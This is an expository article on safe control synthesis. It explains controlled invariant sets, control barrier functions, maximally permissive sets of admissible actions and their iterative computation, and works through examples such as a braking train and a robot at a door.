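# Safe control synthesis with sets of admissible actions

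## Safe sets, invariant sets and certificates

Safe control synthesis uses algorithms to construct controllers that provably keep a real or simulated system, such as a train, car or walking robot, out of dangerous states for as long as it runs. The field takes its models of motion from control theory and its notion of safety from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this notion to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. They informally define safety as the requirement that bad things do not happen, and liveness as the requirement that good things eventually do. A train that never leaves the depot is safe but not useful, so a useful method has to rule out dangerous behaviour and little else. One way to do this is to compute all the safe actions in each state, rather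 than a single controller, and let any other controller choose among them.

### States, actions and learning agents

The state of a system is the list of quantities that matter for its future motion, such as position, heading and speed. A controller is a rule that reads the state and picks an action, such as an acceleration or a steering rate. Actuators have limits, so only some actions are available. For example, brakes may be able to reduce speed by at most 1 m/s each second. A disturbance is any influence on the motion that the controller does not choose, such as wind, a slope or another driver's decision. Much of the theory assumes only that the disturbance stays within known bounds, and requires the controller to keep the system safe under the worst disturbance within them.

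In discrete time the system moves in steps. Saoud and Arcak (2023), in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, write this as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)), where k is the step number, x the state, u the action and d the disturbance. In continuous time a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u, d), gives the rate at which the state changes. Discrete time suits a digital controller, which acts only at intervals, but a proof about the steps does not cover the time between them. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, warn that in practice this time must be checked too. A hybrid system combines discrete and continuous time, with a program making decisions at intervals while the physical system changes continuously.

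Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Its controller is called a policy and may pick actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. A neural policy is one that a neural network computes. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) states the usual objective, which is to find the policy π that maximises the expected value of the sum of γᵗ R(xₜ, uₜ) over all time steps t. Here R is the reward, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because this objective is an average, a large enough gain on ordinary runs can outweigh a rare crash, so a guarantee that the system never crashes has to come from something other than the objective.

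### A train that has broken no rule and cannot be saved

The standard example is a train that must stop before a given point. Platzer and Quesel verified a model of the European Train Control System, and *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), a paper on synthesising sets of safe actions, uses a slightly modified version of it. The train has position p and speed v, and can accelerate at a rate A or brake at a rate B. The network's scheduler assigns it a point e, the end of its movement authority, beyond which there may be obstacles or other trains. The safety requirement is that e − p > 0 at all times. The safe set consists of all states that satisfy this inequality, whatever the train's speed.

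Suppose that B is 1 m/s² and the train runs at 20 m/s. Full braking stops it in 20 seconds at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it needs 200 metres. If the train is 150 metres from e, it is still inside the safe set, but even with full braking it will pass e ten seconds later at 10 m/s. The accident became certain when the distance to e fell below 200 metres.

In general a train needs v/B seconds to stop and travels v²/2B metres meanwhile. The states from which it can still be saved are those with

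e − p > v²/2B.

To see that this condition can hold forever, let h = e − p − v²/2B be the margin that would remain after an emergency stop. If the train's acceleration is a (negative for braking), the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/B). Under full braking, a = −B and the margin stays constant, because each metre travelled shortens both the remaining track and the stopping distance by a metre. A train that starts with a positive margin and brakes fully therefore stops with that margin left.

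By the same formula, no available action ever increases h, because a cannot go below −B. A train whose margin is zero or negative will therefore reach or pass e, whatever the controller does. Kabra and colleagues call braking forever the dominant strategy of this problem, meaning that where it fails, every other strategy fails.

Few systems have a formula this simple, but any system with momentum can reach states where it has not yet violated the constraint but can no longer avoid doing so. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives the same parabola for a robot driving at a wall and calls such states inevitable collision states. Wang and colleagues used a model with five state variables to compute the states from which a small car can stay on a race track, and found that this region shrinks away from the track's edges as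 speed increases.

### Controlled invariance

A controlled invariant set is a part of the safe set from each of whose states some available action keeps the system in that part. In discrete time, with X for the safe set, U for the available actions and D for the possible disturbances, a set K inside X is controlled invariant if

for every x in K, there is a u in U such that, for every d in D, f(x, u, d) lies in K.

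This one-step condition is enough to keep the system in K forever. A rule κ can assign to each state in K one action that the condition provides. If the state starts in K, it is still in K after one step under κ, and so, by induction, at every later step. Saoud and Arcak also use the converse, that if some controller can keep the system in K forever, the one-step condition holds.

The order of the three phrases matters. The action may depend on the state, because "for every x" comes before "there is a u", but not on the disturbance, which comes last. Suppose the state is a whole number and the next state is x + u + d, where the action u and the disturbance d can each be −1 or +1. The set containing only 0 is not controlled invariant, because the controller must choose u before it knows d, and whichever action it chooses, one of the two disturbances moves the state to 2 or −2. A controller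 that knew d in advance could choose u = −d and stay at 0. In continuous time, the definition must also specify what the disturbance may react to. Derajić lets it respond instantly to the control but not anticipate it, reasoning that a guarantee against such a disturbance also holds against any less informed one.

For the train, a disturbance might be a slope or a wet rail that changes the acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² either way. The worst case leaves 0.8 m/s² of braking, so a train at 20 m/s needs 250 metres to stop instead of 200, and the set of savable states shrinks. Conversely, Saoud and Arcak note that, in general, a controlled invariant set remains controlled invariant if one adds available actions or removes disturbances.

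Terminology varies between papers. Wang and colleagues and Derajić call the safe set defined above the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for a controlled invariant set inside it. Many control papers also call every available action "admissible". In the narrower sense, an admissible action is an available action that keeps the system inside a chosen controlled invariant set, whatever the disturbance. A state usually has several such actions.

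### Why there is a largest one

A safe set generally contains many controlled invariant sets. The states in which the train is stopped short of e form one, since a stopped train can stay stopped. The states with e − p > v²/B, in which the train keeps more than twice its stopping distance, form another. Both sets keep the train safe, but they also prevent it from using track that it could safely use.

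The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. Let K₁ and K₂ be controlled invariant and let x be a state in their union. If x is in K₁, some available action keeps the system in K₁, and hence in the union, against every disturbance. The same holds for K₂. The argument also works for infinitely many sets, so the union of all controlled invariant sets inside the safe set is itself controlled invariant. It contains every other such set, which makes it the unique largest one. It is empty if there is no state from which safety can be guaranteed. For the train, it is the set e − p > v²/2B, because no control can keep the train safe from a state outside that set.

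The intersection of two controlled invariant sets need not be controlled invariant. Suppose a token at the middle of a line must step left or right, and may rest once it has moved. The sets {middle, left} and {middle, right} are both controlled invariant, but their intersection, {middle}, is not, because the step that keeps the token in one set takes it out of the other.

Merging is useful because a synthesis method may find several partial answers. Answers given as formulas can be joined with "or", which Kabra and colleagues use to show that any two solutions of their problem have a common improvement. However, the union may have an awkward shape. *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) points out that families such as ellipsoids are not closed under union, so a largest ellipsoidal controlled invariant set may not exist even though a largest controlled invariant set does. A search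 restricted to ellipsoids therefore needs a criterion for the best one, which depends on the application. Iterative algorithms address the separate problem of computing the largest set when no formula for it is available.

### Forward invariance

Lin and colleagues distinguish controlled invariance, which concerns whether a suitable controller exists, from forward invariance, which is a property of the system running under a particular controller. A set K is forward invariant under a controller κ if every trajectory that starts in K stays in K. In discrete time, this means that f(x, κ(x), d) lies in K for every x in K and every d in D. The condition does not include "there is a u" because κ is fixed and only the disturbance can vary.

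The set e − p > v²/2B is forward invariant under the controller that always brakes fully. It is not forward invariant under a cruise control that holds 20 m/s, which lets the train run past e. The set is controlled invariant whichever controller is used. No choice of κ can make a set forward invariant if it is not controlled invariant. The train's whole safe set is not controlled invariant, so tuning a controller cannot make it forward invariant.

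### Certificates

Both properties concern infinitely long trajectories, which cannot be checked one by one. A certificate replaces that check with conditions on individual states. Wang and colleagues define a safety certificate as a function h of the state such that the states with h(x) ≥ 0 form a controlled invariant subset of the safe set. They caution that, unlike a certificate in complexity theory, a safety certificate need not be quick to check.

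The oldest tool for the check is a theorem Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s. A trajectory of a continuous system can leave the region h ≥ 0 only through its boundary, where h = 0. If h is smooth and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the region is forward invariant exactly when ḣ, the rate of change of h along the motion, is at least zero at every boundary state. The gradient condition is necessary. For example, suppose the state is a single number x with ẋ = −1, and let h = x³ describe the region x ≥ 0. At the boundary, ḣ = 3x²ẋ = 0, so the condition on ḣ holds, but the state still leaves the region.

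**Barrier certificates.** *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie) introduced a certificate for systems that have no controller or whose controller is already fixed. Given a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states, a barrier certificate is a function b with b ≤ 0 on all initial states, b > 0 on all unsafe states, and a condition on its rate of change that prevents any trajectory from going from an initial state to an unsafe one. The original version requires that ḃ never be positive. The method can be used on nonlinear systems because it does not require computing which states the system can reach.

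Suppose a train starts at least 300 metres before e, at no more than 20 m/s and with B = 1 m/s², and its controller always brakes fully. Then b = v²/2B − (e − p) + 50 is a barrier certificate for this system. It is at most 200 − 300 + 50 = −50 on the initial states and at least 50 on the unsafe states, where e − p ≤ 0, and it stays constant under full braking.

The original condition on ḃ is stricter than safety requires. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) observe in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that it makes every region of the form b ≤ c invariant, when only b ≤ 0 needs to be. Later versions impose the requirement only on the boundary. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), which certifies neural controllers, requires ḃ < 0 wherever b = 0, and this strict inequality also avoids the problem of vanishing gradients.

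**Control barrier functions.** When the action has not yet been chosen, the condition must require that a suitable one exists. An early definition, which Ames and colleagues recount, required every state to have an available action with ḣ ≥ 0. This is far too restrictive for the train. Its margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/B), so a moving train can keep the margin from shrinking only by braking fully, even with fifty kilometres of clear track ahead.

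The modern definition lets the margin shrink, at a rate that tightens to zero at the boundary. Choose a continuous, strictly increasing function α with α(0) = 0. A smooth function h is a control barrier function if, for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0,

sup over u in U of [ ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ] ≥ 0.

The supremum, sup, is the highest value that the available actions can reach or approach, so the inequality means that some available action keeps h from falling faster than α(h). With disturbances, the worst d is taken after u is chosen, as for controlled invariance. If the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, every sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h) makes the region h ≥ 0 forward invariant. This follows from Nagumo's theorem, because α(h) is zero where h is zero.

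Let h be the train's margin and let α(h) be 0.1 h per second. The train is now also permitted to stop at e, so the set includes its boundary. At 20 m/s and 400 metres from e, the condition allows any acceleration up to zero, so the train may coast. At 300 metres it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 200 metres at the full 1 m/s². A larger factor would let the train brake later, but it would then have to brake harder.

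A barrier certificate thus proves that one given controller is safe from one set of starting states. A control barrier function proves that a safe controller exists and provides a test that any candidate action must pass. Its discrete-time counterpart in *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) requires that for every state x with b(x) ≤ 0 there is an input u with b(f(x, u)) ≤ 0. This is the earlier definition of controlled invariance without the disturbance, applied to the set of states where b(x) ≤ 0.

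Not every function that describes the right region works as a certificate. The distance e − p describes the train's safe set, but its rate of change is −v whatever the driver does, and close to e at high speed no useful α can compensate for that. Candidates often fail because of actuator limits. Xu and colleagues note that every h works if actions are unlimited and always influence ḣ. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models*, stress that with bounded inputs an arbitrary h may fail because its region is not controlled invariant.

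The condition can also fail only because of the choice of α. Lin and colleagues consider the system ẋ = νx(1 − x²) + xu, where ν is a positive constant and the action u lies between −ν/4 and ν/4, with the region −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and h = 1 − x². The region is controlled invariant. With α(h) = νh/2 the condition holds in every state. With α(h) = νh/4 it fails in part of the interior, for example near x = 0.7, where every available action makes h fall faster than α allows. Ames and colleagues prove that, for a closed and bounded region whose h has a nonzero gradient everywhere on the boundary, some α works whenever a suitable controller exists. A failed test can therefore mean either that the region is not controlled invariant and has to shrink, or that α is a poor choice and only needs replacing.

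## Sets of admissible actions and what makes one more permissive

A controlled invariant set guarantees each of its states at least one action that keeps the system inside. Most states have many such actions, and a train driver with a timetable to keep would want to know all of them. Let C be a controlled invariant set inside the safe set. For each state x in C, define

A(x) = { u in U : f(x, u, d) lies in C for every d in D }.

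A(x) contains every available action whose possible next states all lie in C. These are the admissible actions at x, and the rule that assigns A(x) to x is a set-valued policy. In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) define the same set for models of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They use the action a car's existing controller chooses if that action is in A(x), and replace it otherwise.

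### Why any choice from the set is safe

A(x) is nonempty for every x in C. Because C is controlled invariant, some available action u has f(x, u, d) in C for every d, and that u is in A(x) by definition. Conversely, if the policy leaves at least one action at every x in C, then C is controlled invariant, so checking either property also checks the other.

Any controller that chooses from A(x) is safe. If x(k) lies in C and the controller picks an action from A(x(k)), then by definition x(k+1) lies in C whatever the disturbance. By induction, a run that starts in C stays in C at every step, and C contains no unsafe state. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller picks, so it may use memory, randomness or a neural network, and an operator may swap it for another controller halfway through. A proof of forward invariance, by contrast, covers one controller and must be redone for another.

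A safety guarantee for every controller that follows a rule means little without the non-emptiness result. If the rule permits no actions, no run can follow it, so the guarantee holds trivially.

### The train's admissible accelerations

Suppose the train's controller chooses an acceleration a once per second, between −1 and 0.5 m/s², and holds it for the whole second. With B = 1 m/s², the set of states from which the train can still stop in time is e − p > v²/2. After one second the train has speed v + a and has travelled v + a/2 metres, provided it does not come to rest during that second. The new state lies in the set if

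(e − p) − v − a/2 > (v + a)²/2.

At v = 20 m/s this becomes

e − p > 220 + 20.5a + a²/2.

The right-hand side increases with a over the whole available range, so the admissible accelerations form an interval from −1 to an upper limit that depends on the distance.

| Distance to e at 20 m/s | Admissible accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 201 m | −1 to about −0.95 |
| 215 m | −1 to about −0.25 |
| 221 m | −1 to about 0.05 |
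| 231 m | −1 to 0.5, the whole range |

This check also covers the time between decisions, because the margin left after an emergency stop never grows. If the margin is positive at the end of the second, it was positive throughout.

Disturbances shrink the admissible set because the invariant set is smaller and the next state must lie in it even after the worst disturbance. With the earlier disturbance of up to 0.2 m/s² from slopes and wet rails, the invariant set is e − p > v²/1.6. At 20 m/s, the train must now have more than 275 metres left before it may coast, instead of 220.

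For a fixed action such as coasting, the inequality also determines the states in which the controller may choose it. Those states form the action's guard, and the synthesis tool CESAR finds such guards for the train automatically.

### Larger invariant sets permit more

One set-valued policy is at least as permissive as another if, in every state, it permits every action the other permits. Suppose C₁ and C₂ are both controlled invariant and C₁ lies inside C₂. If u is admissible at x with respect to C₁, every possible next state under u lies in C₁ and hence in C₂, so u is also admissible with respect to C₂. The policy that C₂ induces is therefore at least as permissive as the one C₁ induces, and it also permits at least one action in each state of C₂ outside C₁.

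Choosing a small set can greatly restrict the admissible actions. For example, the set e − p > v² requires the train to stay more than twice its stopping distance from e. At 20 m/s and 405 metres from e, staying in this set requires braking at about 0.37 m/s² or harder. With the full set e − p > v²/2, every available acceleration is admissible in the same state, because the train has more than 200 metres beyond its stopping distance.

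Let C* be the largest controlled invariant set inside the safe set. By the argument just given, the policy it induces is at least as permissive as that of any other invariant set. It is also true that no safe rule can permit more, even one that depends on the whole history of the run. Suppose some rule always permits at least one action and keeps every run that follows it safe forever. Let R be the set of states that these runs can visit. From each state in R, the rule permits some action, and all the next states are also in R. R is therefore controlled invariant and lies inside C*. Every action the rule permits leads only to states in C*, so the policy of C* permits that action too.

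For a pure safety requirement, a most permissive set-valued policy exists, is unique, and depends only on the current state. It forbids an action only when some disturbance could then carry the system to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, prove the same result for turn-based games on finite graphs between a controller and its environment, and describe the largest winning strategy as staying in the winning set.

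In continuous time, permissiveness depends on α as well as on the size of the region, because the control barrier condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) determines which actions are admissible in each state. At 20 m/s and 300 metres from e, α(h) = 0.1h forces the train to brake, while α(h) = 0.3h permits the whole range of accelerations up to 0.5 m/s². A cautious α thus excludes actions without making the invariant set smaller. There is no largest α, and in the limit of ever larger α the condition restricts the train only at the boundary.

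### Three cases without a largest set

The argument for C* works because, unlike with other requirements, one can judge an action by the states it leads to without knowing what the controller will do later or what anyone else is doing now.

A robot at a door can either wait or go through, and it must eventually go through. It may wait any fixed number of times first. A policy that permits all these behaviours must always permit another wait, so it also permits waiting forever. Bernet and colleagues generalise this argument into a proof. They take an infinite run that fails the requirement although the controller could still have won from every state along it. For each finite beginning of that run, some winning strategy follows the beginning and then goes on to win. A policy that includes all these strategies permits every beginning, and therefore the whole failing run. They conclude that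 only safety games have a largest winning strategy.

Even among policies that depend only on the current state, there may be no most permissive winning policy. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, give an example with two locations, each of which has a move to the other and a move to the goal. Forbidding the move from the first location to the second guarantees that the system reaches the goal, and so does forbidding the reverse move. If both moves are allowed, the system can go back and forth forever. The two policies are incomparable, and no winning policy contains both.

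A total risk budget causes a different conflict. Suppose a robot must cross two rooms with a total collision risk of at most 1%, and in each room it can go slowly without risk or fast with a 1% chance of collision. One policy may permit both speeds in the first room and only the slow one in the second, and another may do the reverse. The union of these two policies permits going fast in both rooms, for a total risk of almost 2%. Adding the remaining budget to the state mostly resolves this conflict, because the requirement becomes that the budget never falls below zero. This is a safety requirement with a largest policy, which permits going fast in either room but not in both. If the limit applies only to the average risk over runs, that policy still excludes some acceptable controllers. For example, a controller that chooses its speed in each room by tossing a fair coin has a total risk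 just under 1%, yet it goes fast in both rooms in a quarter of its runs.

The last conflict arises when agents choose their actions separately. Two vehicles reach a junction and collide only if both go. A central controller can allow every pair of actions except (go, go), which is the largest safe set. If the vehicles choose independently, each needs its own set, and every combination of actions from the two sets must be safe. The first vehicle can have {go, wait} if the second has only {wait}, or the reverse, but giving both {go, wait} would allow a collision. The safety requirement does not determine which vehicle should get the larger set, so someone has to assign priority.

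*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) studies controllers that can force events to happen as well as block them. Such a controller can force only one event at a time, so a supervisor that is most permissive in its choice of forced events generally does not exist.

### From allowed events to allowed behaviours

The idea of permitting as much as possible comes from supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in the 1980s for systems that evolve through discrete events rather than continuous motion, such as production lines. A supervisor observes the sequence of events so far and returns the set of events it allows next, which must include any uncontrollable events. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can disable options but cannot make things happen.

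Their example is a coffee machine with two recipes: one grinding step followed by two brewing steps, or two grinding steps followed by three brewing steps. After a customer presses the button, which is an uncontrollable event, the supervisor allows only grinding. After one grinding step, it allows either a second grinding step or brewing, which leaves the choice of recipe open. After two grinding steps, it allows only brewing, because no recipe has a third grinding step.

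Here, one supervisor is at least as permissive as another if, after every history, it allows all the events that the other allows. A supervisor can be as safe as possible simply by disabling every event it can, so the theory also requires it to be non-blocking, meaning that from every state the system can reach, some path to a completed task remains. If any safe and non-blocking supervisor exists, there is a unique most permissive one. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, characterise the behaviour it allows as the largest fixed point of an operator on sets of event sequences.

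The requirement to reach a goal has no largest policy, but non-blocking does, because it is weaker and only requires that completion stay possible. A non-blocking supervisor for the robot at the door may allow both waiting and going at every moment, because the door stays open throughout. The robot may then wait forever. Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt (2020) express non-blocking as a game in which the environment cooperates, and note that this game has a most permissive strategy while the standard game of visiting a goal infinitely often does not.

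Comparing permitted sets state by state can also count permissions that no run uses. Bernet and colleagues instead compare behaviours: one strategy subsumes another if it allows every play that the other allows from every starting position where the other wins. They work with parity games, in which each position has a number and the controller wins an infinite play if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. Parity games can encode goals as well as safety. A largest winning strategy may not exist, but they prove that there is always a winning strategy that subsumes every memoryless one.

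Their construction adds counters to the state. Each counter records visits to positions with a given odd number, and resets when the play visits a position with a smaller number. Keeping the counters from overflowing is a safety requirement, so there is a largest policy that meets it. For the robot at the door, this gives a rule such as "wait at most five times". The limit is arbitrary, since a limit of six would permit more, and the game with counters may be exponentially larger than the original. Even so, their algorithm finds a permissive strategy within the best time bounds then known for finding the winning positions alone.

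*The Similarity Control Problem with Required Events* (2026) ranks supervisors by simulation rather than by inclusion of behaviours. One controlled system simulates another if it can match each step the other takes and keep matching from then on. A supervisor is maximally permissive in this sense if the system it controls simulates the system under any other solution.

### Putting a number on what a policy blocks

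Neither of the two policies for the robot with a risk budget includes the other, but a numerical measure can still rank them. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, assign a penalty to each action in each state and add up the penalties of the actions that a policy blocks. If going fast matters more in the first room than in the second, the designer sets a higher penalty for blocking it in the first room. The policy that allows speed in the first room then has the lower total and counts as more permissive.

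A multi-strategy is a set-valued policy, and it is sound if every controller that complies with it meets the requirement, whatever the environment does. In one example, a robot must travel between locations while a second robot may get in its way, and the expected number of moves may be at most 5. Two routes meet this limit, one with 3.5 expected moves and one with exactly 5. The best multi-strategy without randomisation leaves both routes open and blocks a single action, for a penalty of 1. If the limit rises to 16 moves, a multi-strategy can permit every action. Permissiveness therefore depends on the requirement, and penalties are only useful for comparing multi-strategies for the same system.

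Dräger and colleagues distinguish static penalties, which they sum over all states, from dynamic penalties, which weight each blocked action by how often the system would reach the state where it is blocked. With dynamic penalties, blocking an action in a rarely visited state adds little to the total penalty.

Randomly varying the permitted set can lower the penalty further. Suppose the first of two actions earns one unit of reward and the second earns none, the expected reward must be at least 0.5, and blocking the second action incurs a penalty of 1. A fixed set must exclude the second action, so its penalty is 1. A multi-strategy that tosses a coin, permitting only the first action on heads and only the second on tails, meets the requirement with an expected penalty of 0.5.

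The problem of the robot at the door remains with randomisation, however. If the policy blocks waiting with some small probability ε at every step, the robot is certain to go through eventually, and the penalty is only ε. The penalty can be as close to zero as one likes, but at zero the robot may wait forever. Dräger and colleagues use a two-state example of this form to prove that an optimal randomised multi-strategy does not always exist under static penalties. Without randomisation one does exist, because there are only finitely many multi-strategies to compare.

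Finding the most permissive sound multi-strategy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently. The proof is a reduction from Knapsack, the problem of choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Choosing which risky actions to permit within a risk budget is a similar problem. In practice, the search can be encoded as an integer optimisation problem. The solver produces a series of sound and increasingly permissive multi-strategies, so a user who stops it early still has one that meets the guarantee, though it may be less permissive than the best possible.

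A sum of penalties can grow without limit over a run that never ends. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead uses the average number or weight of the moves that the strategy blocks. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (Brihaye and Goeminne, 2023) extends penalties to the task of reaching a target within a cost limit. The motive is robustness, since a strategy that prescribes a single move leaves the system stuck if a bug makes that move unavailable.

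When the controller chooses the timing of an action, permissiveness can mean tolerance for imprecise timing. In *Computing maximally-permissive strategies in acyclic timed automata*, Clement, Jéron and colleagues (2020) let a strategy propose an interval of delays and an opponent pick the exact delay within it. They measure a strategy's permissiveness by the shortest interval it proposes. Earlier work gave each interval a penalty of one divided by its length and added the penalties up. By that measure, a strategy with a single half-second interval (penalty 2) counts as more permissive than one with three one-second intervals (penalty 3), even though the first requires more precise timing.

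Clement and colleagues also object that a policy allowing every winning move is permissive only locally, as the train illustrates. At 20 m/s and 231 metres from e, all accelerations are admissible. If the train accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for one second, it has 210.75 metres left at 20.5 m/s and must then brake at about 0.97 m/s² or harder. If it brakes fully instead, the whole range is admissible again at the next decision. The most permissive policy allows both, and an agent that always takes the most aggressive action allowed will soon have almost no choice left. Experiments are needed to measure how much a learning agent gains from the wider choice.

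### Conditions on whole runs

A different way round the problem of the robot at the door is to stop describing a policy as a set of actions per state. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe a set of strategies by three kinds of condition on the moves. The controller must never take an unsafe move. It may take a co-live move only finitely often. And if a run keeps returning to a state where a move from a live group starts, the controller must take some move from that group infinitely often. (These strategy templates are unrelated to the templates with unknown coefficients that synthesisers use for certificates.)

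For the robot, "go" forms a live group by itself. Any finite amount of waiting complies, but waiting forever does not, so the template captures exactly the winning strategies without an arbitrary limit of five or six waits. The template is harder to enforce at run time, however, because no single wait violates the condition. A monitor that inspects one action at a time can block unsafe moves immediately, but it cannot distinguish a harmless delay from the start of an endless one.

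Anand and colleagues call a template maximally permissive if every winning strategy follows it. Their safety template, which consists only of unsafe moves, has this property. Their templates for richer goals aim for permissive sets that are efficient to compute and easy to combine. An earlier template by Baier and colleagues does capture all winning strategies, but Anand and colleagues report that it is more complicated and loses more strategies when several objectives are combined.

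In the version for simultaneous moves, the controller must choose before it knows the disturbance, as in the definition of A(x). *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety template that permits an action only if every simultaneous move by the opponent leaves the play in the winning region, and proves that this template is maximally permissive. This is A(x) with the opponent's move as the disturbance.

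When robots move simultaneously, achieving a goal can require random choices. In their example, a robot must enter a green cell alone while another robot circles the same small grid. The other robot can counter any predictable choice of direction, so the first must give both directions a positive probability. The template must also rule out probabilities that shrink too quickly, so it requires the probabilities of the useful moves to sum to infinity over the run. In the door example, a robot that goes through with probability 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on is still waiting after n tries with probability 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. With probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, it has about a 58% chance of waiting forever. These templates for goals always leave at least one winning strategy, but they exclude some others, so they are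 not maximally permissive.

Templates are useful when requirements change. To add an objective, one computes its template separately and imposes its conditions along with the existing ones. On 1,400 benchmark games, the 2023 tool found every position from which the controller can win, and it ran much faster than existing solvers when objectives were added one at a time. The method can fail in principle, because two templates may conflict.

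The simplest conflict is between safety requirements. Suppose the token is in the middle of its line, and one requirement forbids it to step left while another forbids it to step right. Each requirement has a sound policy, but the two policies together allow no action. A controller that follows both is still safe on paper, but it has no action to take. The conflict can be resolved by removing such states from the invariant set and then recomputing the actions allowed in the remaining states.

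## Computing the largest invariant set by iteration

Removing one state from a candidate set can leave other states without a safe action, if their only safe actions led to it. An algorithm therefore has to keep removing states until every remaining state has an action that leads back into the set.

For a set V of states, let Pre(V) contain the states from which some available action leads into V whatever the disturbance:

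Pre(V) = { x : there is a u in U such that f(x, u, d) lies in V for every d in D }.

The standard procedure, which dates from the early 1970s, starts with the safe set, V₀ = X, and repeatedly computes Vₖ₊₁ = Pre(Vₖ) ∩ X. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Yang and Ozay, 2020) notes that Vₖ contains exactly the states from which some controller can keep the system in X for at least k steps. With one-second steps, the state of the earlier train that reaches e after ten seconds even under full braking stays in the set for nine rounds and is removed in the tenth.

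The procedure never removes a state from which the system can be kept in X forever. Let K be any controlled invariant set inside X. K lies in V₀. If K lies in Vₖ, each state in K has an action that keeps the system in K, and hence in Vₖ, so K also lies in Vₖ₊₁. If a round removes nothing, every remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the remaining set. That set is then controlled invariant, and it is the largest such set in X because it contains all the others.

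### An iteration that never finishes

An example is the system x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5, no disturbance and the safe set |x| ≤ 1, where x⁺ is the next state. Each step doubles the distance from zero, and the action can reduce the result by up to 0.5. The system can therefore move from x into the region |x| ≤ b exactly when |x| ≤ (b + 0.5)/2. Starting from 1, the bound falls to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and after k rounds it is 0.5 + 0.5/2ᵏ, which approaches 0.5 but never reaches it.

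Stopping early gives a set that is not invariant, and running more rounds before stopping only delays the exit from the safe set. After three rounds the set is |x| ≤ 0.5625. From x = 0.5625, the best actions lead to 0.625, 0.75, 1 and then 1.5, which is outside the safe set. The set also permits unsafe actions, such as u = −0.45 at x = 0.5, which leads to 0.55. From there, even the best actions give 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3.

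The limit, |x| ≤ 0.5, is invariant, and its admissible actions are easy to read off:

| State | Admissible actions |
|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | −0.5 only |
| x = 0.25 | −0.5 to 0 |
| x = 0 | −0.5 to 0.5, the whole range |

Adding a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction to the next state lowers the limit to 0.4. With a disturbance of up to 0.6, the first round leaves |x| ≤ 0.45 and the second leaves nothing, because the disturbance can push the state out of that region whatever the control input.

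One can also work outwards from a small invariant set. The state x = 0 can stay put, the states with |x| ≤ 0.25 can reach it in one step, and further rounds extend the bound to 0.375 and 0.4375. Each of these sets is invariant, because every state in it can move to the previous, smaller set, so it is safe to stop at any round. *Controlled Invariant Sets* (Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses such sets to prove convergence for linear systems. However, the method needs an invariant set to start from.

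### Finite state sets and grids

If the system has finitely many states, the iteration ends, since every round that changes the set removes at least one state. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) proves this for systems in which a larger state always leads to a larger next state. For these systems, with a suitable safe set, whenever Vₖ contains a state it also contains every smaller state, so a program need only store the largest ones.

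For a continuous system, the usual approach is to divide the region into cells and treat each cell as one state. To keep the result sound, a cell may stay only if a single action takes every state in it, under every disturbance, into the cells that remain. The iteration then ends, but the result depends on the cells. For x⁺ = 2x + u:

- Cells of width 0.25, with an edge at zero, give the exact answer, −0.5 to 0.5.
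- Cells of width 0.2, also with an edge at zero, give −0.4 to 0.4. The cell from 0.4 to 0.6 contains states that cannot be saved, so the whole cell goes.
- Cells of width 0.4, with one centred on zero, give nothing at all. After two rounds only the central cell remains, and every action spreads it over an interval twice its width.

Coarse cells also reduce the choice of actions. With cells of width 0.2, the cell from 0.2 to 0.4 permits only actions from −0.5 to −0.4, whereas the exact set permits any action from −0.5 to 0 at x = 0.25.

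Finer cells close most of this gap. For models that include a neural network, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) prove in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* that if some action takes a state strictly inside the target set, every small enough box around that state passes the test. Their algorithm sorts boxes into those that form an invariant set, those that lie outside the largest one and those still undecided, so the user can see how much the approximation might be missing. Over each box, the bounds on the next state are linear in the action, so the available actions divide into finitely many pieces with the same test result throughout, and the algorithm needs to try only one action from each.

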